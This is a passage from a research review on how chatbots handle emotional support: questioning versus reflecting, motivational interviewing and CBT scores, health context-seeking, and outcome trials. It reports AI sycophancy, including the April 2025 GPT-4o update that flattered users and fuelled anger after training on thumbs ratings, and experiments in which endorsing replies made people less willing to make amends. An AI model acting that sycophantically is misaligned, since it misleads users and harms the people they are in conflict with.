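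The team reduced the questioning by turning the ten moves into tools that the model had to select before replying. In the human sessions, the share of turns with a request for information fell from 64.4% to 44.1%, and the share with a reflection or validation rose from 18.2% to 36.4%. Describing the same moves in the written instructions had little effect. So a model may be able to reflect more than its usual replies suggest. However, this scheme counts reflection and validation together, so some of the increase could be remarks like "It makes sense that you're hurt", which show little understanding of why.

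### High scores for motivational interviewing

Jha and colleagues' instructions pushed models in the other direction. Their long prompt explained the principles and techniques of motivational interviewing and warned that ending every reply with a question can seem mechanical. They chose ten models from a public leaderboard as of 31 May 2025: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and two Nemotron versions of Llama.

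On 96 practice transcripts, most of the models scored at least "fair" on all four MITI measures, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 typically made more than two reflections per question. These two and Grok 3 then wrote alternative replies for the psychiatrist's 34 real sessions.

Zhu and colleagues tested their simulated smokers with three counsellors, all based on the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. The first had a standard MI prompt. The second had the same prompt, plus running updates on the client's progress and guidance on what to do next. The third was instructed to persuade and confront. GPT-5.2 also produced the MITI ratings, so they are less independent than the human ratings in Jha and colleagues' study. The table's ranges for GPT-5.2 cover two kinds of simulated client.

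| Counsellor | Average MITI rating (1 to 5) | Complex share of reflections | Reflections per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist, real sessions | – | 39% | 1.2 |
| Three models, same sessions | above 4 | 96–99% | 2.8–8.7 |
| GPT-5.2, standard MI prompt | 3.81–4.70 | 95–96% | 0.82–0.90 |
| GPT-5.2, with running guidance | 4.37–4.44 | 86–90% | 0.56–0.63 |
| GPT-5.2, confrontational | 1.05–2.19 | 65–68% | 0.17–0.26 |

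The models in the real sessions outscored the psychiatrist on both behaviour counts, but the comparison is biased in their favour. Their typical reply was 27 to 46 words long, while the psychiatrist's was seven. Jha and colleagues point out that "yeah" may be the most natural response to a client but gets no code, while a complex reflection in the same place raises the score.

The models also benefited from the psychiatrist's questions, because they saw the real conversation up to each point, not their own earlier replies. In one session, the psychiatrist asked a man how seeing his father drink early in the morning had affected him. The man described having to put his father to bed, and the models reflected his anger and helplessness. When he mentioned that his father drank his alcohol straight, the psychiatrist asked, "No dilution?", while Gemini commented that the experience had drawn a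 clear line for him about drinking. Gemini interpreted more than the psychiatrist did, but it relied on what the psychiatrist's questions had brought out.

That can't be the whole reason the models reflected so much, because Baldo and colleagues also had models continue human sessions, and those models mostly asked questions. The studies used different instructions, models and kinds of therapy.

Older results that Jha and colleagues cite also suggest that the prompt matters. In 45-minute conversations with human actors, GPT-4o with a simple prompt averaged only 2.5 on the MITI's ratings about change and 2.7 on empathy and partnership.

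Zhu and colleagues' results show that more reflections per question isn't always better. With their more demanding simulated clients, the counsellor with the standard prompt made 0.90 reflections per question and got 23% of clients to commit to a next step. The counsellor with running guidance made 0.63 and got 99% to commit, though it had an unfair advantage because the simulator supplied information about when the client was ready to move on. With simpler simulated clients, even the confrontational counsellor succeeded 89% of the time, so a simulated client's agreement can be very weak evidence of good counselling.

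### One suspected cause for opposite patterns

Chiu and colleagues thought RLHF might be why their models asked too little and advised too much. They pointed to its focus on the next reply and its reliance on judges without relevant expertise. Baldo and colleagues suggested that RLHF and similar training may be why their models asked too much. Neither team tested its explanation.

Preference training has changed since 2024, so both could be right about their own models. But we can't settle this from transcripts of finished models, because many other things affect how often a model asks questions. When Chiu and colleagues changed GPT-4's instructions, the share of its replies that asked about experiences rose from 29.9% to 57.0%, while the same change left the larger Llama 2 at about 47%. In Baldo and colleagues' study, removing the human clinician's earlier turns roughly halved GPT-5.6 Terra's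 questioning.

Shaikh and colleagues' before-and-after comparison of small open models avoids this problem, but only a developer could repeat it on a commercial chatbot.

The counsellors in these comparisons are imperfect too. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), peer counsellors often made too much small talk and told inappropriate stories about themselves during sessions. If a chatbot differs from such a counsellor, the difference may be an improvement.

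### Live sessions with real clients

Most of these studies used fixed or simulated clients, who can't be confused by a reply or decide to hold something back. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues instead had 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress each do one live CBT session with a chatbot, and compared the chatbot's competence with that of human therapists in 18 earlier studies.

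In the sessions described in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026), the clients were university students with problems such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations. Sessions lasted 30 minutes and averaged 49 messages. The chatbot ran on the researchers' own equipment, and another model tracked the time and prompted it to move from building rapport to working on the problem.

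Graduate students scored the transcripts on a standard scale of CBT competence. The chatbot averaged 38.1 out of 66 after adjustment, compared with 40.3 for the human therapists. It reached the usual threshold of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. The gap with human therapists was significant overall, but not when the researchers used only the six studies they judged high quality.

According to Dolan, the chatbot did better than human therapists at conveying empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively. It did worse at identifying a client's key beliefs, guiding the client towards their own insights and adapting the treatment to the person. These differences resemble the contrast between sounding caring and understanding someone's situation, and they appeared in conversations where clients could answer the chatbot's questions.

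The human scores came from other studies with different clients and raters, which makes the contrast less certain. The chatbot's raters also knew they were assessing an AI. A therapist can ask many questions and still miss a key belief, so the scores don't show that the chatbot asked too few.

*TherapyGym* (2026) found a similar imbalance in eight models, including versions of Gemini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. The models scored highest on understanding and interpersonal skill, and struggled to set an agenda or assign homework. But each model wrote only five messages to a simulated patient, and another language model, Claude 3.7, did the scoring. In an exchange that short, a high score for understanding may largely reflect how understanding the replies sounded.

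### Asking for missing facts about health

Developers can measure whether a model asks for information it needs. HealthBench, a set of tests that OpenAI built with physicians, includes a context-seeking category. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that this category checks whether a model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them. Physicians write a rubric for each conversation, so a reply can earn credit for a good question.

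In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, released that May, does about as well as its best models on a combination of health tests and much better than GPT-5.3 Instant, from March 2026. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists recognising when more context is needed as part of progress in health. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that the new model beat GPT-4o and physicians' written answers in all five categories of OpenAI's evaluation, scoring as high as 89.9%.

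These broad scores could rise even if chatbots got no better at asking for context. Search Engine Journal reports a more specific result from a review of 3,500 responses, in which GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for needed context less often than older models or the physicians did. So a widely used chatbot can be good at recognizing what it doesn't know, at least about health. The comparison with physicians may be a little unfair, since a physician writing a single answer has less reason to ask questions than one with a patient in the room.

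Context-seeking is easier to define in medicine than in a falling-out between friends, because doctors can often agree on which facts would change the advice.

*Health-SCORE* (2026) condensed HealthBench's rubrics into 29 general criteria that developers can also use as rewards in training. A reward for noticing missing context could offset any preference ordinary raters have for immediate answers.

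### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user feedback changing a commercial chatbot's manner comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that the new version's replies were geared to pleasing users, both through flattery and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

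OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, the existing signals had kept the model's sycophancy in check.

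Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The company launched it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of people and compare the results. The testers had been asked to focus on tone and style but hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

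This is stronger evidence about training than the transcript comparisons, because OpenAI knew what it had changed and saw the behaviour change within days. It supports the idea that users' immediate approval can push a chatbot towards validating and endorsing what they say. A user who complained about selfish friends might well have given a thumbs-up to a reply that agreed.

However, the update combined several changes, so the thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI also described what the model said too much of, but not whether it asked fewer questions. The pattern of likes on TalkLife makes a drop in questions plausible, but checking would require counting the questions in both versions' replies to the same messages.

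### What developers say they want

OpenAI says it starts from the principles in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, and then uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models those principles. The Model Spec tells models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking for more information. It also tells them not to be sycophantic.

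Anthropic published a similar document, called a constitution, for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic accepts that people may rely on Claude for emotional support, and wants Claude to show that it cares whether they have other support too. It also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion.

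Both documents therefore allow comfort and questions, and reject flattery. They help less with the user whose friends are upset, because a model has to identify that there may be more than one explanation before it can consider asking. Training can also override a written principle if it rewards conflicting behaviour, as the GPT-4o update showed.

### Questions that keep the conversation going

Movva and colleagues found that raters in the HH-RLHF dataset were more likely to prefer a reply if it ended with a stock question. Raters could therefore encourage a chatbot to end every reply with a question, so the habit doesn't prove that a company set out to prolong use.

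One way to judge a chatbot's question is by what the chatbot could do with the answer. The answer to "How did they find out?" could change its advice. "Would you like me to write a message to your friends?" offers a service, which may be welcome, but the chatbot wouldn't learn from a yes why they are upset. If it then writes a cheerful invitation to lunch before learning about the boss, the offer has prolonged the conversation and made the misunderstanding worse.

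Researchers could also replace the user's answer with a different plausible one and see whether the advice in the next reply changes, much as Andukuri and colleagues did with invented users. If the advice stays the same, the question probably served little purpose, although some people benefit from putting an answer into words. Coders can't make this check if they read only the reply that contains the question.

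Researchers should also study how chatbots respond when the user has said enough or wants to leave. Baldo and colleagues' sessions can't show this because they told the models never to end a conversation and to invite new topics when one ran out. They also told the simulated patients to send at least 40 messages. A better test would have users write "Thanks, I'll talk to them tomorrow" and record whether the chatbot wishes them luck or asks another question.

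## What happens to people who use chatbots for support

A transcript can show whether a chatbot tried to keep a user from leaving, but not whether the user talked to their friends the next day or how that went. To learn that, researchers have to question people after the conversation, and preferably again some weeks later.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read one AI-written reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as leaving someone out, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds.

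Each participant was randomly assigned to receive either agreement or disapproval. In the live chats, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower the agreement group scored than the disapproval group on seven-point scales.

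| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Every time, participants rated agreeing replies higher than disapproving ones but were less willing to repair the relationship after reading them. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one.

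The researchers didn't include a neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. So the gap could come from agreement making people less willing to apologise, from disapproval making them more willing, or from both. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the chat, not whether anyone went on to apologise.

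The first experiment separated the effect of endorsement from that of a caring tone. Some participants read a warm, informal version of the reply and others read a machine-like version with the same content. Whose side the reply took mattered, but its tone had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends or how they rated the reply's quality. This is a reason not to treat all caring language as harmful, although a friendly tone is not quite the same as expressing sympathy.

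Replies that agreed with the user also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. A chatbot that has just called the user's friends selfish may be less likely to ask how they heard the news. But Cheng and colleagues didn't count questions, so the experiments can't show whether a question would have made people more willing to apologise.

The agreeing version of GPT-4o endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so it was not an extreme case. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

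### When the chatbot knows more about the user

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tracked people for longer in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

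By then, 76% of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% in the hobby group. People followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice. So if a chatbot recommends regular lunches to someone who owes their friends an apology, they may well arrange the lunches.

The advice didn't make people better off than a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, the advice group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's, and at the follow-up there was no difference. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether following the advice had made them feel better, which is consistent with their measured well-being. However, every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

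The trial also varied how much information GPT-4o had about the user. In half of the advice conditions, it received the user's demographic details and their answers to the well-being questionnaires and to questions about their chosen topic. These users followed the advice slightly more often (78% against 74%). Those who followed it also found it more helpful, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher on the study's combined score, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.08. GPT-4o gave about the same amount of advice either way, so the quantity of advice doesn't explain the difference.

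This is some of the most direct evidence that a chatbot's knowledge of a person's situation helps that person later, and here ratings improved along with outcomes. But the benefit was small, and even the better-informed GPT-4o did no better than the hobby chat. Users gave their details on a form, so the trial tested the value of having that information rather than asking for it in conversation, where a question can follow up on what the person just said but can also annoy them.

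### Chatbots designed to treat distress

Trials of purpose-built chatbots show larger benefits, but most compare the chatbot with no support. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot with 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 of them got four weeks of unlimited access, and the other 104 got none during the trial.

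After eight weeks, Therabot users' symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and their concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19%. These are changes from the users' own starting scores, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. Users also reported a bond with Therabot similar to the one patients report with human therapists. The trial tested only one chatbot, so it can't show whether a chatbot that users like more would also help them more.

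Therabot did ask users about their situation. In Dartmouth's example, when a user feels nervous and overwhelmed, it might reply, "Let's take a step back and ask why you feel that way." It also used what it learned to choose later questions. But its training covered cognitive behavioural therapy more broadly, and people used it for about six hours on average, sometimes in the middle of the night. The questions, the therapy techniques, or simply having something that answered at that hour may have helped. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls the trial encouraging but recommends larger ones, ideally with an active comparison.

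A chatbot called overit relies more on questions. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) assigned 254 people to either a single session with overit or a survey alone. The chatbot, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, first asks what happened and how the person feels. It then looks for a belief such as "I'm not good enough", asks about the evidence for and against it, and suggests other ways to see the breakup.

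A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the overit group and 3.7 in the survey group, from a starting average of about 36. After roughly a month the gap between the groups had narrowed to 2.6 points, mainly because the survey group had kept improving. About a third of participants didn't answer the one-week questionnaire. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to drop out, this may have inflated the effect.

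People rated overit highly for empathy even though it challenged them, so good ratings and good outcomes went together. Some found its directness uncomfortable, and a common request was for fewer questions per message. Menzel and colleagues can't attribute the benefit to the questions, because the survey group had no conversation and, unlike the overit group, didn't see a recovery score. For a next trial, they suggest comparing overit with a chatbot that offers only empathic support.

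In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to use a solution-focused therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or neither for three weeks. The therapy chatbot began each session by identifying the person's problem and what they hoped for, then guided them towards a small step they could take. The ChatGPT group talked about whatever was bothering them.

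Depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations in the therapy group and 0.44 in the ChatGPT group, compared with using no chatbot. The difference between the two groups wasn't significant, and neither group had a significant change in anxiety or general well-being. So starting with a fixed routine of finding out about the problem showed no advantage, although groups of 44 and 60 people are too small to rule out a modest one, and ChatGPT may also have asked plenty of questions. In the ChatGPT group, 62% of people completed every session, compared with 39% in the therapy group. People may have liked ChatGPT more, but some of the therapy sessions were also longer. If they did like it more, that didn't lead to a larger benefit.

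### Smokers who answered questions

Chatbots based on motivational interviewing (MI) mostly ask questions and reflect back what users say, so their results bear more closely on exploration. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, had 106 smokers talk to one. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In an automated assessment, 98% of the chatbot's remarks were classed as consistent with MI, a higher share than for human counsellors, yet the smokers rated it as less empathic than typical human counsellors. Ali and colleagues compared the smokers only with their own earlier answers, so any conversation about smoking might have produced the same gain.

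Kumar and colleagues describe a study by Almusharraf and colleagues in which a simpler, scripted MI chatbot also raised smokers' confidence, by 0.8 points after a week among 97 smokers. The gain in the newer study was 0.9 points larger, but better reflections may not be the reason, because the two groups of smokers may have differed in many ways.

Randomised comparisons provide weaker support for reflections. A study by He and colleagues compared a motivational interviewing chatbot with a neutral one. Both increased motivation to quit, and users received them about equally well. In an experiment by Brown and colleagues with four versions of a chatbot, the most developed reflecting version was rated more empathetic than the one that only said "thank you". It also did better on readiness to quit, but not on confidence.

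Brown and colleagues suggested that asking the questions might be enough to raise confidence. That would support the use of exploratory questions, but every group answered them, so any rise in confidence could also have come from thinking about smoking for a few minutes or filling in the same form twice. These results also concern how smokers felt about quitting, not how much they smoked afterward.

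### Changing how caring a chatbot sounds

The main experiment in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* varied the empathy of a chatbot exercise coach and kept the rest of the conversation much the same, so that differences in outcome could be traced to empathy. All three versions of the coach covered the same topics and used the same model, GPT-4o. One was instructed not to be empathetic, another responded in its usual manner, and the third recognised openings for empathy, such as self-criticism, and responded much as a health professional would. Over six weeks, each participant was due to use each version for two separate weeks.

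People rated the chatbot version without empathy slightly more useful than the most empathic one (4.06 out of 5, against 3.87), but they walked slightly more with the empathic one (4,885 steps a day, against 4,741). Neither difference was significant. Participants' intention to follow the advice rose significantly faster with the empathic version, by about 0.08 points a week on a five-point scale. Caring statements may therefore have done some good that users didn't notice, whereas the worry about preference training is that users' ratings overstate the good such statements do. But only 13 of the 33 people who started provided usable data, so the result could easily be due to chance.

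The same paper describes a trial by Chauvin and colleagues that varied how directive an MI-based virtual coach was. Older French adults rated the less directive versions as more empathic. A week after the single session, those versions had also increased motivation and confidence about overcoming obstacles to exercise. Empathy ratings and outcomes rose together in this trial, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking questions, since a coach can become less directive by asking more, reflecting more or just advising less.

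*Moodie* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a chatbot designed to support people who fear missing out on what others are doing. Both groups' fear and ability to manage their emotions changed by similar amounts, but this was a small, early design study that could have missed a real difference. Users' opinions of the two chatbots did differ. Users found GPT-4o formal and lacking in emotional depth, and complained that it put list-like advice between brief expressions of support. Most users of the purpose-built chatbot preferred its emotional support to its practical suggestions.

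None of these trials assigned distressed people to receive comfort, questions, reflections or advice and then checked how they were coping weeks later. Such a trial would be practical. It would need about 400 people per style, or 1,600 in total, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two styles, and Luettgau and colleagues recruited more than that. It would also need each participant's rating of the conversation, to show whether the style people liked best was the one that helped most.

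### Comfort as a benefit

Comfort can also be valuable in itself. Someone who feels less alone for an evening has benefited, even if the problem remains. Doctors count pain relief as a benefit even when it cures nothing, and some troubles, such as bereavement, have no solution that a chatbot could find by asking questions. If a rater prefers a sympathetic reply because it is comforting, the rating reflects part of the reply's benefit to the user.

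*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the subject was negative. The study didn't establish whether the effect lasts. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research linking chatbot conversations to less loneliness and, for some users, fewer suicidal thoughts, which are benefits that go beyond feeling better.

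Luettgau and colleagues made a different comparison and found that personal conversations left people feeling slightly worse than chats about hobbies. Talking through a problem with a chatbot could have this effect and still be better than writing about it alone.

Users who feel heard may also tell a chatbot more, which would help it understand them. In *Moodie*, GPT-4o's manner made people less willing to express themselves. An exploratory question could work better after a kind sentence, because the user may be more willing to explain that the boss broke the news.

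Anderson and colleagues argue that momentary relief is a poor guide to long-term well-being, because people get used to pleasant experiences and some worthwhile things, such as hard physical training, feel bad at the time. They would measure regret and progress towards goals instead. Their argument makes sense when discomfort brings a later benefit, as it may have done for the people whose beliefs overit challenged. It is less persuasive for someone who is grieving and has no goal to work towards.

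Comforting the user can also harm other people. If a chatbot agrees that the user's friends are selfish, the user may feel heard but never give the friends the apology they are owed, and the friends don't get to rate the reply. Anderson and colleagues distinguish empathic support from endorsement for this kind of reason. Cheng and colleagues' result on tone suggests that chatbots can offer support without endorsement in practice, since replies that disagreed with the user could still be warm.

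Repeated comfort from a chatbot could have effects that don't show up in a single conversation. In a trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people used ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Among those asked to discuss personal topics, 43% of conversations were mainly about emotional support. The paper reports that such support shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose it. People who come to prefer chatbots to friends may lose support that a chatbot can't replace, though the loss would be much smaller for someone with nobody to talk to.

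The value of comfort is usually no reason to skip a question, because one message can both comfort and ask. In the worked example, comfort was worth 2 and asking before advising was worth 9, so a kind sentence followed by "How did they find out?" could be worth 11 to the user. The two conflict only when the question spoils the comfort, as it might for someone whose dog died that morning.
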